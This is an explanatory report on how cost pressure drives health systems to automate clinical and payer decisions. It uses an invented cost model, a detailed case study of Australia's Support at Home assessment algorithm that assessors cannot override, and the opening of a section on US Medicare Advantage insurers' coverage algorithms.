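# Automating clinical assessment and therapy: how cost pressure removes human decision-makers

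## Why institutions automate clinical decisions

Automating clinical decisions means using software to decide how urgent a patient's case is, what is wrong, what care the patient should get and when that care should end. Doctors, nurses, therapists and other clinicians used to make these judgements. Insurers, public health services and governments drive much of this automation because clinicians are expensive and, in many places, in short supply. Some programmes involve no clinician. In others, a clinician still meets the patient and fills in the form, but software calculates the result. In Australia, for example, human assessors cannot override an algorithm used for home care.

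The decision-maker is the person or system whose output determines what care a patient gets, regardless of who signs the form. Job titles are a poor guide to who decides, because people can keep signing forms after they have lost the power to decide. The payer is the insurer, government or health system that pays for the patient's care.

### The decisions in an episode of care

Clinical assessment means gathering information about a patient (history, symptoms, examination, tests, questionnaires) and drawing conclusions from it. Therapy is treatment, and in mental health it usually means a course of structured conversations, such as cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), in which a patient learns to notice and change habits of thought and behaviour. Much of this work, such as asking about sleep, typing up notes and booking rooms, involves no decision about care.

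Clinical care involves decisions at several points. Suppose a man rings a health service because he has felt low for a month. Triage, the first assessment, determines how urgently he is seen and by whom; a mistake here can leave a suicidal caller in a queue. Diagnosis comes next, because depression, bipolar disorder, an underactive thyroid and bereavement can all cause low mood but are treated differently. Someone then sets the level of care, anywhere from a self-help programme to a hospital bed, and chooses a treatment. In talking therapy, the therapist keeps making treatment decisions during sessions, for example by dropping the session's plan after hearing something alarming. Finally, someone judges whether he is well enough to manage after discharge.

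Payers also decide whether care is medically necessary and therefore covered, a check called utilisation review. When this is done before the care is given, it is called prior authorisation. If the payer refuses, the patient can still have the treatment but must pay for it or go without. Medicare Advantage plans, the private insurers' version of the American public insurance for older and disabled people, made nearly 53 million prior-authorisation determinations in 2024, or about 1.7 per member, according to the American Hospital Association's *Costs of Caring* (2026).

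### Why clinician time is the target

Staff are the largest item in a hospital's budget. The American Hospital Association, which lobbies for hospitals, puts labour, including purchased services, at about 60% of American hospitals' expenses in 2025. In England, NHS trusts' spending on permanent staff and their own pool of temporary staff rose from 48.47% of NHS England's day-to-day budget in 2022–23 to 50.07% in 2024–25, according to the Department of Health and Social Care's *Written evidence to the NHS Pay Review Body* (2025). The English figures exclude family doctors and agency staff, so they are not directly comparable with the American one.

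The standard economic explanation for the rising labour cost of health care is the cost disease, which William Baumol and William Bowen described in the 1960s. Baumol (1995), in *Health Care as a Handicraft Industry*, explained it with an imaginary economy that produces only cars and performances of Haydn quartets. The labour cost of one unit of anything is the hourly wage divided by the output per hour. In the car plant, output per hour and wages both rise 4% a year, so the labour cost of a car stays the same. The time it takes to play a quartet doesn't change. If the musicians' pay rises 4% a year to keep pace with the car workers', the cost of a performance also rises 4% a year and doubles in about eighteen years, without any greed or waste.

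A fifty-minute therapy session is much like Baumol's example of a string quartet. He gave two reasons why car-factory methods are hard to apply to medicine. Cases differ, so someone must diagnose each patient before treatment, and the quality of care depends, or is believed to depend, on the personal attention each patient gets. From 1948 to 1992, the price of a physician's services in the United States rose by more than 5.5% a year, while general inflation was 4%, which was enough to more than double the price in real terms.

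He also observed that television had not cured the cost disease in music, because as transmission became much cheaper, live performers made up a growing share of a broadcaster's costs. The same would probably happen in a clinic that automates its notes, bookings and bills. The clinician's judgement would make up a larger share of the remaining costs, so the clinic would look there next for savings.

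Baumol's cost disease does not fully explain rising health spending. The Department of Health and Social Care reports that the quality-adjusted productivity of publicly funded health care in England grew 0.9% a year from 1995–96 to 2019–20, a similar rate to the wider British economy's. A sector that keeps pace with the economy should not suffer much from the cost disease, although productivity then fell sharply in the pandemic and remains 7% to 8% below its earlier level in acute hospitals. For the European Union, *Estimating the drivers and projecting long-term public health expenditure* (Medeiros and Schwierz, 2013) found that national income and the relative price of health services both affected spending, but that significant growth remained after allowing for them. In American hospitals, workforce costs rose 5.6% in 2025 while drug spending rose 13.6%, according to the American Hospital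 Association. Hospital managers target staff time partly because they have considerable control over who does tasks such as answering the phone, but little over the list prices of drugs.

Baumol did not think that rising costs forced anyone to cut care. He calculated that if productivity across the economy grows 2% a year for fifty years, a country can have more than three and a half times as much of everything, including health care, even though health care's share of national spending climbs from 12% to over 35%. He feared that governments would mistake the rising share for something they could not afford, and let the quality and quantity of services fall. On his argument, budget-holders choose to automate under real cost pressure, but society as a whole could afford not to.

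Staff shortages are harder to dismiss as a reason for automating, because more money cannot quickly produce more psychiatrists. WHO's *Health workforce* projects a worldwide shortfall of 11 million health workers by 2030, up from the 10 million WHO projected in 2022. In the United States, 137 million people, about 40% of the population, live in areas that the government designates as short of mental health professionals, and the average wait for behavioural health care is 48 days, according to the National Center for Health Workforce Analysis' *State of the Behavioral Health Workforce, 2025* (2025). The center projects that in 2038 the supply of psychologists will meet 48% of demand and the supply of adult psychiatrists 50%, even if people seek care at today's rates.

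Payers are partly responsible for the American shortage of mental health providers. The National Center for Health Workforce Analysis reports that only 46% of psychiatrists took new patients in 2017 on Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes. It also reports that mental health providers give low rates and paperwork as their main reasons for staying out of insurance plans. A payer that buys software because it cannot find therapists may lack them partly because it pays too little.

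In England, the pressure shows in the hospital waiting list, which reached 7.38 million treatments in September 2026, according to *NHS wait list sees third consecutive monthly increase* (2026) in the insurance magazine COVER. Some patients are waiting for more than one treatment, and LBC's *NHS waiting list hits 7.37million despite record treatment levels* reports that the 7.37 million treatments outstanding in August belonged to 6.24 million patients. Waits have nonetheless been getting shorter. NHS England's *NHS elective performance at 5-year high amid record demand* reports that almost 66% of those on the list in September had waited less than 18 weeks, the best proportion for five years. The government has promised to raise this to 92% by March 2029.

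### Five ways a person loses the decision

Much medical software only informs clinicians. A program marks a shadow on a scan or warns that two drugs interact, and the clinician decides what to do. This is true only if she has the time and information to form her own view, can act on it without penalty, and has the final say. Each arrangement below breaks at least one of these conditions.

The simplest way to remove a human decision-maker is outright replacement, in which the software's output takes effect without a clinician seeing the case. One example is unguided digital therapy, a treatment programme that a patient works through without regular contact with a human supporter. Guided digital therapy keeps this contact, though often much less of it than ordinary therapy needs.

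An institution can also hand the work to a cheaper worker who follows a script. A call handler without a clinical licence reads out questions, enters the answers and passes on the result. Whoever wrote the script made the decision months earlier, without hearing the caller. This doesn't require a computer. The institution saves money because professions differ in training and pay. In mental health, psychiatrists may prescribe, psychologists assess and give therapy, and peer workers offer support based on their training and their own experience. The National Center for Health Workforce Analysis suggests wider use of support workers as one remedy for the workforce shortage, which is acceptable as long as the tasks fit their training.

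Institutions can also remove the override, which is a clinician's authority to replace the software's result with another. Without it, a highly qualified clinician may still carry out the whole assessment, but her role is only to supply data for the calculation.

Targets can also take decisions away from clinicians, though less visibly. The rules still let clinicians override the software, but the manager counts how often each one does. If a therapist must explain every departure from the recommended number of sessions, and her appraisal includes how often she agrees with the software, she will override it only in the cases that worry her most and accept its recommendation where she merely has doubts.

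Nominal review is sign-off by a person who lacks the time, information or authority to change the result. A doctor who must clear 400 files in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when one's own evidence contradicts it, makes changes even less likely, because the reviewer starts from the machine's answer and needs a reason to reject it. Officials and vendors often promise a "human in the loop", meaning that a person must act before an automated result takes effect. Nominal review meets that definition, so the promise alone does not guarantee that the person can change the result.

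Software that at first only informs a clinician's decisions can also come to make them through deskilling, the loss of an ability by relying on software to exercise it. A clinician who can no longer judge a case herself can't make much use of her power to override the software. *AI and Mental Health Care*, a collection of expert answers published by the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, reports that surveys of mental health professionals found both worry about deskilling and hope for greater efficiency. One contributor, the psychiatrist Daniel Barron, expects software to take over routine tasks while clinicians concentrate on complex decisions. The collection reports few direct job losses in mental health care so far. This is reassuring about employment, but it doesn't show that clinicians still make the decisions, because four of the five arrangements keep a person in a job.

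### A simple model of the choice

Whether an institution gains by dropping human review depends on five quantities. The numbers in this table are invented and only illustrate the calculation.

| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| c | cost of human review, per case | 60 |
| k | cost of the software, per case | 2 |
| d | rise in the probability of an error when review goes | 0.01 |
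| H | harm that one error does, in money | 20,000 |
| s | share of that harm that falls on the institution | 0.1 |

Dropping review saves c − k per case. It also adds errors, whose expected cost per case is d·H, but the institution pays only the fraction s of that. So the institution gains if

c − k > d·s·H

while society as a whole gains only if

c − k > d·H.

With the invented numbers, automation saves the institution 58 per case. The added harm is 0.01 × 20,000 = 200 per case, but the institution bears only a tenth of it, or 20. The other 180 falls on patients, their families, other hospitals and public funds. The institution therefore gains 38 per case, while society as a whole loses 142. If the institution adds a nominal review, in which a doctor signs off on each case at a cost of 3 but catches no errors, it still gains 35 and has a doctor's name on the file.

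Whether the institution gains depends on s, the share of the cost of injuries that it bears. In the example, it stops gaining when s passes 0.29 (58 divided by 200). In *Who Pays for Medical Errors*, Mello, Studdert and colleagues (2007) examined 465 cases in which medical care had injured a hospital patient and found that hospitals bore an average of only 22% of the cost. According to the Commonwealth Fund's summary of the paper (2008), hospitals bore 30% of the cost of injuries due to negligence, and the share that individual hospitals passed on ranged from nothing to 97%. The records came from 24 hospitals in Utah and Colorado in 1992, so they are old and don't concern software, but they do suggest that a small s is common in medicine.

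Lawsuits raise s less than one might expect. *From Medical Malpractice to Quality Assurance*, in Issues in Science and Technology, recounts an older American study which found that only 2% of negligent injuries led to a malpractice claim. In the same study, claims that did not match the researchers' own finding of liability outnumbered those that did by three to one. A hospital therefore pays for claims, but what it pays depends only loosely on how careful it has been.

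The software cost k may also be an underestimate. A licence may cost 2 per case, but connecting the software to patient records, training staff and governing the data also cost money. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences warns that these costs can cancel short-term gains, and calls real-world savings from AI in mental health "largely theoretical" so far. The evidence is better for guided digital therapies, which generally don't use AI. A 2022 systematic review found them cost-effective for depression and anxiety.

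Now suppose that the error saves the payer money. An insurer's software wrongly refuses a treatment that would have cost b. The insurer's condition becomes

c − k > d·(s·H − b).

If b is 5,000, again an invented number, the right-hand side is 0.01 × (2,000 − 5,000), or −30. The insurer now profits from the errors, and would gain by dropping review even if review cost no more than the software. Society also saves b if nobody provides the treatment, but it bears all of H, so the comparison is 58 against 150 and society still loses. If the patient or the hospital pays for the treatment instead, the insurer has only shifted b to them.

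Appeals push the other way, since an overturned refusal gives the insurer nothing except delay. According to an analysis that the American Hospital Association cites, Medicare Advantage plans denied about 17% of initial claims and 57% of the denials were eventually overturned. At that rate the insurer in the example keeps on average 43% of b, or 2,150, which is still slightly more than the 2,000 that an error costs it. Hospitals meanwhile spent nearly $18 billion in 2025 on getting denials reversed, the association reports, and none of that appears in an insurer's calculation. (A reversal does not prove that software, or anyone, was careless; some denials fall because the hospital sends in a missing document.)

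If the software makes fewer errors than the reviewer did, d is negative. With d at −0.002, the institution gains 58 from cheaper review and 4 from fewer errors, while society gains 58 plus 40, so their interests don't conflict. Whether d is negative in practice varies by task and depends on the evidence on human and machine accuracy. But a small s can still keep an institution from buying more accurate software. If that software cost 80 per case instead of 2, the institution would be paying 20 more than it pays for human review and receiving only 4 of the benefit, so it would refuse, even though society would have gained 20. An institution shielded from the harm of errors therefore buys too much cheap automation and too little that is more accurate but expensive.

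The model leaves out the patients waiting to be seen. When clinicians are scarce, an hour that software frees is worth more than the wage for that hour, because the clinician can see someone else. If W is that extra value per case, society gains when c − k + W > d·H. In the original example, a W above 142 would turn the loss into a gain. This seems to me the best argument institutions have.

Alison Darcy, whose company made the therapy chatbot Woebot, reports in the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care* that patients of one New Jersey health provider followed up with the chatbot at about four times the rate at which they completed ordinary referrals. These are early data from an interested party, and they don't show whether patients got better. The collection also warns that poorer patients may end up with software alone while richer ones keep their clinicians.

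### How payment changes who gains

In the model, a single institution pays for review and keeps the saving. Real health systems split these roles between different bodies, and the method of payment determines which body has which role.

Under fee-for-service, the payer pays the provider for each consultation, test or session, so the provider gains from software that lets its staff bill for more of them. If the fee depends on a licensed person having done the work, the provider does not gain from removing the clinician altogether and has good reason to keep one signing off. Each service costs the payer money, so it saves through utilisation review, and by doing that review cheaply. Both may therefore automate, the provider to bill for more services and the payer to limit what it pays for.

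Medicare Advantage insurers and some provider groups receive a fixed sum per patient and keep what they do not spend. Saving clinician time and withholding treatment both increase that surplus. An untreated patient may get sicker and cost more later, which limits the incentive to withhold care, but the organization bears that cost only if the patient is still a member.

The pressure to cut costs can be just as strong in a public service with a capped budget, where savings go to other patients or to closing a deficit rather than to shareholders. The Department of Health and Social Care expects the NHS to raise productivity by 2% a year, which it equates to £17 billion in savings, and will give no extra money for pay awards. According to *Is the era of annual NHS top-ups over?* (Harvey-Rich and Warner, 2026), NHS spending in England has almost always grown faster than planned, but 2025–26 seems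 to have been different. A national service should in principle have a high s, since it treats the people it has failed. But the manager who drops the review is responsible for one budget in one year, and the cost of the harm may fall on another hospital, on social care or on the manager's successor.

### Why measurable cost beats unmeasured quality

Even a manager who cares about patients has to work with the figures she receives. She sees cost per case and waiting times every month, but a missed diagnosis may go unnoticed for years, and the only record of a patient who gives up on treatment may be a closed file.

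*Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) can explain why an employer might pay a fixed wage even when it has good measures of output and staff who respond strongly to bonuses. For example, a worker might divide her effort between closing cases and taking care over each one, and find both equally tiring. If she earns bonuses for both, she will do some of each only when the bonus rates are equal. If nobody can measure care, the employer can't pay a bonus for it, and any bonus for closing cases draws her effort towards closing them. The employer does better to pay a salary with no bonuses and rely on the care she is willing to take anyway.

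A target that rewards agreement with the software goes against this advice, as does a contract that pays a vendor by the number of cases its product handles. The people who choose the software and set its thresholds have to divide their effort, and they will focus on whatever their superiors measure.

Automated decisions could be far easier to audit than the private judgements of several hundred therapists. Software can log every case in the same form, so an institution could link the software's decisions to later hospital admissions, or have clinicians reassess a random sample without seeing the software's answer. But audits cost money, and an institution that bears a tenth of the harm has correspondingly little incentive to measure it. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences reports that few health systems have systematically tracked whether adopting AI reduces emergency visits, hospital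 admissions or dropout from therapy.

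## Australia's home-care algorithm that assessors cannot override

Support at Home is the Australian government's programme of subsidised care for older people living at home. It began on 1 November 2025, when the Aged Care Act 2024 came into force. Applicants first meet an assessor, who asks about their health and daily life and enters the answers into software called the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT). The software determines whether they qualify, how much money they will get and their place in the queue, and the assessor cannot change the result even if they think it is wrong.

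### From the interview to the funding level

The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system* reports that assessors work for organisations contracted by the federal Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, which awarded five-year contracts worth A$1.5 billion in December 2024. Officials told a Senate inquiry that assessing someone with complex needs can take up to three hours and that about 24% of assessments take place by phone, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*.

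The assessor works through a set of questions and, depending on the answers, may also use one or more of 11 clinically validated instruments. These are standard questionnaires and tests that researchers have checked for how well they measure a condition. The instruments in the tool's 2023 trial included a depression scale, two incontinence scales, a mobility index and a test of memory and thinking designed for Indigenous Australians.

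The answers then go into a classification algorithm. According to officials' talking points from October 2025, which the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) later released under freedom-of-information law, the algorithm considers a person's needs at three levels. The first is functional ability, meaning what the person can do unaided. The second is how well their current help meets their needs. The third is "compounding factors", which make a person's case more complex than those of others with similar abilities and help. The Aged Care Rules 2025 set out the first two levels but omit the third, which consists of regression equations that give each factor a numerical weight based on past data.

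The result is one of eight funding levels, a place in the more basic Commonwealth Home Support Programme, or no ongoing support. Level 1 is worth A$10,732.20 a year, according to Carevo's *Support at Home Classification 1* (2026). The government deducts 10% of that for care management, which leaves A$9,658.98 for services.

A separate algorithm puts each person in a priority category, such as urgent, medium or standard. The category matters almost as much as the funding level, because the government limits the number of places and an approved person may wait months for one. In 2025 an earlier Senate inquiry counted over 200,000 people waiting for a package or an assessment, and recommended that the government work towards ending the rationing (Parliament of Australia, *Aged care service delivery*).

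Assessors can also type notes into free-text fields, but the algorithm doesn't use them to set the funding level or the priority. Officials told the Senate inquiry that feeding the notes into the algorithm was "not practical", and that the notes help the assessor write a support plan afterwards. Suppose an assessor writes that a man's daughter, who cooks and cleans for him, is about to move abroad. If none of the fixed-answer questions covers this, the note can't raise his funding, though it can shape his support plan.

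The department insists that the tool is not artificial intelligence. It told The Medical Republic that it knew of no AI in aged care needs assessments and had no plans to introduce any (*DoHDA nitpicks ‘AI’ v ‘algorithm’ rather than answer the question*). That seems fair, since the tool applies fixed rules and equations to a form. But assessors cannot change the result, whether or not the tool counts as AI.

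### How the override went

The department began prototyping the tool in 2020. In February 2021 a royal commission on aged care recommended replacing two existing assessment processes with one. Flinders University oversaw a small trial in 2022 in which assessors tried the tool on actors playing older people and could override its results. A three-month pilot with real clients followed in April 2023 and produced 22,002 assessments.

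The department then hired consultants, Taylor Fry, to judge whether the pilot's data were good enough to build a classification system. Taylor Fry did not examine the algorithm in their review, which the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing has released. They considered a system that would run alongside human funding assessments in 2024–25, and thought it prudent to run such a system for a while without affecting anyone's funding. They wrote that it was "out of scope" to examine whether the system would perform well enough to replace a human decision-maker. They understood that the department would test the model substantially and use the results to help decide how far a human kept final responsibility.

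Taylor Fry also found gaps in the data. Fewer than 3% of participants (about 660 people) had completed each of the depression and two incontinence scales, probably because most people did not meet the criteria for them. Assessors hardly used the cognitive tests in the first half of the pilot, until the department reminded them to. Taylor Fry still expected the data to be a rich source for analysis. But an equation based on few cases of a condition will be less reliable for people who have it, and an assessor's own view would be most useful for those people.

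According to evidence at the Senate inquiry, the decision to remove the override came in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget. Greg Pugh, a senior official in the department, said only that it was "made by government". Assessors seem to have found out much later. HelloCare (2025) reported that the department's May 2025 workforce guide still allowed them to accept or adjust the tool's result. On 31 October 2025, the day before the programme began, the department planned to publish a revised manual and have managers phone the assessment organisations about the change.

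Under the revised manual, assessors may override the tool only to recommend residential care or certain short-term services, such as restorative or end-of-life care. They may not use the override to move someone from level 3 to level 4 of ongoing home support. The department made no exception for First Nations people, though it encouraged assessors to choose culturally appropriate tests. The override function remained in the software, and the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *My Aged Care Assessor Portal User Guide 7* (2026) still has a section on it. Officials planned to monitor its use from the first day and to raise any improper use with the organisations as part of managing their contracts.

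In March 2026, opposition senator Paul Scarr questioned the legal basis for the ban on overrides. He told the Senate that he had found the ban in a user guide, and that the rule the guide cited, section 81-10, did not mention overriding (Scarr, 2026, *Senate Speech*). The department holds that section 81-10 doesn't need to mention it. The Act requires officials to classify people by the criteria in the Rules, and the department reads those criteria as allowing no ongoing level other than the tool's result. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, later agreed that the law gives assessors no authority to substitute their own decision. If so, the department can't restore the override by rewriting its user guide.

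### The decision "to run the algorithm"

Formally, a person still makes the decision. An assessment delegate approves each result, using legal powers the department has passed down. At the Senate inquiry, the independent senator David Pocock asked what the delegates were for if they could not change the information in front of them. Julia Atkinson, an assistant secretary in the department, called them a check and balance within the assessment. She said "the decision taken by the assessor is to run the algorithm" and to confirm that the answers accurately represent the person.

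The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing describes the arrangement differently in its *Statement on automated administration actions*, a notice that the Act requires. There it states that decisions on the level of ongoing home support "are automated". The notice also covers decisions on priority categories and on the order in which people receive places.

The two accounts are compatible if the human decision covers only the accuracy of the answers. If an assessor records that a woman can get out of bed alone when she can't, the tool will calculate the wrong level of care, and a careful delegate may notice. But a delegate who is sure that every answer is right and that the level is still too low has to approve it. The delegate's approval may be a valuable check on the form, but it is only nominal review of the level of care. The decision-maker is the algorithm or, more exactly, the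 officials who wrote its rules.

This division of labour also affects who gets the blame. When newspapers reported that people called the tool's results cruel, a spokesperson replied that the algorithm "relies on assessors documenting their advice in the IAT first". Monique Ryan, an independent MP, answered that an assessor's input can be right and the output still "entirely wrong", according to The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong*. She is right to separate the two kinds of error, because assessors can prevent input errors but only the department can correct a bad rule or a badly chosen weight.

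Officials could not tell the inquiry how often delegates had challenged a result. The department could collect this information cheaply by asking each assessor to record the level she would have chosen, even if her answer did not change the result. A pattern of disagreement, for example over people with dementia, would show where to look for faults in the formula.

### The government's case and the question of money

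Pugh told the inquiry that under the old Home Care Packages programme, people with similar clinical needs often received "vastly different outcomes" depending on where they lived and who assessed them. In 2024–25, assessors approved roughly 20–25% of packages at level 4, the highest level, but as many as 60% in some jurisdictions. He added that some people received more than they needed, and pointed to the A$4 billion in unspent funds that had built up in the old packages. The government argues that money for aged care is limited, so an unnecessarily large package for one person leaves less for others, and that fixed rules share the money more fairly than hundreds of individual judgements.

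The regional figures are good evidence of a problem. People in one area may well be older or frailer than people in another, but that is unlikely to explain all of such a large gap. Fixed rules would remove the part that arises because some assessors are more generous than others when given the same facts, but two assessors could still score the same person's memory or mobility differently, particularly if one visits and the other phones. And if the formula underrates a condition, it will treat everyone who has it consistently but unfairly.

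The A$4 billion is weaker evidence. Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* reports that the aged care minister, Sam Rae, described the money as incorrectly allocated. But people may leave money unspent because no local provider has staff, because they can't afford their own contribution or because they are saving for a bad month. According to the news aggregator Head Topics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*, an MP told Parliament that the government had underspent by A$1.4 billion in the last financial year, and Rae blamed limits on providers' capacity. If a shortage of providers can leave money unspent under the new programme, it could have done so under the old one.

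Some financial motives are on the record. The department planned to use the pilot's data for budget costings as well as for the classification system. The government decided through its budget process to use the algorithm, and Pugh complained that packages were too generous. It is an inference that the government removed the override to cut spending or tuned the algorithm to give low results. The official reasons in the released papers are legal certainty and consistency. The department withheld many passages, including legal advice and internal deliberations, so the papers can neither confirm nor rule out the inference.

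Any saving would come mainly from smaller packages. The government saves little on assessors' time, because an assessor still conducts the whole interview. The assessment contracts cost about A$300 million a year, and the packages cost far more. About 390,000 people held ongoing packages at 30 June 2026. If the algorithm gave each of them A$1,000 a year less than an assessor would have (an invented figure), the government would save A$390 million a year, more than the contracts cost. This saving would build up slowly, because the department did not reassess people who moved across from the old programme.

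In the earlier model's terms, the important quantity here is b, the cost of care that an error avoids, rather than the cost of human review. The federal government bears some of the cost when a package is too small, because it subsidises the nursing homes where people may go when care at home fails. But some of the cost falls on state governments, which run the public hospitals, and some on families.

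Total spending has not fallen. Rae says the aged care budget has doubled since 2022 to A$44 billion, and the government has added tens of thousands of places. Individual packages could still have shrunk, since a government can fund more people and give each of them less. Comparing awards before and after November 2025 for people with similar needs would be a better test.

### Reviews, waits and complaints

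Someone who disagrees with a decision has 28 days to ask the department to reconsider it. By late March 2026, about 800 people had done so, according to Healthed. The department told the Senate inquiry that it had finalised 181 of roughly 800 requests and reached a different decision in 24 of those 181 (13%).

Later figures look worse for the original decisions. Aged Care Guide (2026), published before the Senate's July vote on the override, reports that reviewers had affirmed 92 decisions and varied or set aside 132. Another 215 requests were withdrawn, and 102 had no legal standing. Reviewers changed 59% of the decisions they ruled on, or 24% of all 541 outcomes.

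Neither percentage is an error rate for the algorithm. People who ask for a review are more likely than others to have a good case, while many frail people with a good case will never ask. The requests also cover decisions by assessment organisations in general. And a reviewer who has to apply the same Rules can presumably correct a wrong answer on the form but can't assign a different level for the same answers. If so, successful reviews mostly correct wrong answers, and someone whose form is accurate but whose level is too low has little to gain from asking for one.

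Waiting times have improved. At 30 June 2026, everyone in the urgent category was receiving funding within a month, according to Aged Care Insite's *Aged care wait times fall as human override debate intensifies* (2026). The wait for medium-priority applicants had fallen from eight or nine months to five or six, and for standard-priority applicants from as much as 11 months to seven or eight. Little of this improvement can be credited to the algorithm, because the government released 83,000 additional places in 2025–26. The figures also group people by the priority they were assigned, so someone whom the tool wrongly rated as standard is counted as having waited the normal time for that category.

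Head Topics reports that more than 106,000 people were still waiting for their approved level of help at 30 June, and that over 6,400 had died while waiting, according to data from earlier in the year. Many people who need aged care are near the end of their lives, so some would have died during even a short wait. The deaths show why priority matters, but they don't show that the algorithm assigned it badly. People also wait to be assessed. In October 2025 that wait averaged 53.5 days, and about 113,150 people were in the assessment queue.

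Most evidence that the tool underestimates need comes from individual cases. Ageing Australia, which represents care providers, has collected more than 150 examples of incorrect results, according to Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool* (2026). Providers have a financial interest because they earn more from larger packages, and nobody can calculate an error rate from a collection of complaints. SocialMag's *Aide à domicile* (2026) describes a troubling complaint to the Ombudsman from a family whose mother had a progressive neurological disease and substantial needs, and faced a wait of ten to eleven months.

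A commentary in Aged Care Insite argues more generally that each of the 11 instruments has its own error rate and that these errors compound. Whether they do depends on the formula. If it adds up many scores, errors in opposite directions partly cancel out, but if it uses thresholds, one wrong score can move a person down a whole level. The commentary's stronger point is that no studies have examined how well the assessments predict the services people go on to use or what happens to them. Without such studies, neither the department nor its critics can say how often the tool is wrong.

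### The Ombudsman and the Robodebt comparison

The Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, opened an investigation in April 2026, which the Australian Human Rights Commission welcomed (*Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments*, 2026). His report appeared on 26 October. He found that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably and that the public could not learn from the available information how an assessor's inputs led to a result (EconoTimes, *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions*, 2026). He also wrote that the department had set up a legal framework without understanding important parts of it, and might still not understand them (Orange City Life, *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions*).

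The ombudsman's findings concern the law, the department's openness and its supervision of the system. He did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or establish how often they were wrong. UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair* reports that the department had not enforced the quality controls in its contracts with assessment organisations or checked that all assessors had the clinical qualifications they needed. These failures weaken the department's defence of the tool, since Pugh told the Senate inquiry that the IAT "is only as strong as the information entered into it".

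According to Aged Care Guide, a Senate committee heard evidence that the department never trialled the algorithm before rollout. The department cites 22,000 live trials in 2023 and more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25 that informed later changes. The Ombudsman found that the trials and consultations had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. The department had therefore not tested the arrangement that took effect in November 2025.

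Critics often compare the system to Robodebt, an earlier government scheme that used automated calculations to demand repayment of welfare debts that many people did not owe. *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm* (Egan, 2026) reports that Ryan asked Rae in Parliament in February 2026 whether his reforms were "robo aged care". Peter Willcocks, a member of the government's own aged care advisory panel, has made the same comparison.

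Robodebt had no proper legal basis, while the Aged Care Act expressly allows automated decisions. An investigator can also check a debt against payslips, but no document records the correct amount of care for a particular person. But under both schemes, someone who thinks the result is wrong has to contest a calculation they can't see.

The Ombudsman assessed the department against two recommendations from the royal commission on Robodebt. The first was that people affected by automated decisions should have a way to seek review and an explanation in plain language, and that agencies should publish the business rules and algorithms. The second was to have a body monitor and audit such decisions. He found that the department had complied with neither, and said the IAT would remain a "technological black box" unless the department became more open about it.

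Officials had discussed this before the programme began. In an email of 19 October 2025, one official wrote that outside experts could scrutinise the algorithm because it was "not a black box model", but noted that the Rules left out the regression equations. Officials with access to the equations can trace every result, but outsiders could not do so for almost a year after launch. The department published information about the classification algorithm on 6 October 2026. The Ombudsman welcomed this, but said it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use the information to reproduce the results.

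### Attempts to restore the override

On 2 July 2026 the Senate passed a bill, against the government's wishes, to restore the override by letting qualified assessors overturn a result if they believed the tool had underestimated someone's needs or priority. The Greens, the opposition Coalition and Pocock jointly sponsored it, according to the Australian Greens' *Labor’s failed aged care reforms cop another whack from the Senate* (2026). HelloCare (2026) reports that the bill would also require notices to explain how the assessor had used the tool, and give people assessed since November 2025 the right to a new assessment. The bill then stalled in the House of Representatives, where the governing Labor Party has a majority.

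The government argued that a broad discretion would undermine fairness and slow access to care. This objection has some force because the override in the bill works only upwards. Generous assessors could raise people's levels while strict ones left them unchanged, so the old differences between regions would begin to return and spending would rise. Parliament could reduce this risk and keep the override by letting assessors adjust results in either direction, with a written reason. The department could then publish how often each organisation did so. The department already planned to monitor overrides and has the means to collect the reasons.

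In July the government announced a narrower measure that would let assessors refer results to the department in extenuating circumstances, and it gave further details on 16 October. The System Governor, the office that administers the Act and on whose behalf the department acts, would have the power to change a result. The government expects referrals to start in January 2027. They might suit rare and complicated cases, where a second opinion is worth the delay, but would work much less well if the formula underrates a common condition, because assessors would have to refer thousands of people one at a time. The Ombudsman doubted that the procedure was sufficient. He recommended that delegates themselves be able to substitute a decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or against the person's interests. The department "noted" this recommendation.

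In November 2026 the Senate committee published an interim report with 19 recommendations, including one to change the law immediately to allow overrides at the point of assessment. *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (Yesil, 2026) reports that the committee found flawed scoring was causing severe delays in care and raising costs. The government has commissioned an independent review of how the system sets funding levels and priorities, and expects to table the review's report in Parliament in the first half of 2027.

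## American insurers' algorithms and the doctors who sign the denials

Unlike Australian assessors, who cannot change their algorithm's result, doctors who review requests for American insurers can approve any care they judge medically necessary. The insurers say that only a doctor can refuse care on medical grounds, but patients suing some of them allege that the doctors' decisions were a formality. Most of this dispute concerns older people who need rehabilitation after a hospital stay. Patients or their families accuse UnitedHealthcare, one of the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers, of letting a program called nH Predict decide when coverage would end.

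### Why a shorter stay raises the insurer's margin

A Medicare Advantage insurer receives a fixed payment per member and in return must cover almost everything that traditional Medicare covers, including stays in skilled nursing facilities. These facilities, often part of nursing homes, provide short-term nursing and therapy to people recovering from an illness, injury or operation. Medicare covers up to 100 days there, with a co-payment after the first 20.

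Suppose an insurer pays a facility $500 a day. A 17-day stay costs it $1,500 less than a 20-day stay, and the insurer keeps the difference because the government pays it the same amount either way. It saves more if the patient never goes to the facility. *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, puts the average cost in traditional Medicare in 2022 at about $14,650 for a stay in a skilled nursing facility and $1,907 for 30 days of nursing and therapy visits at home. Medicare Advantage insurers negotiate their own prices, so their saving may differ from this $12,743 gap.

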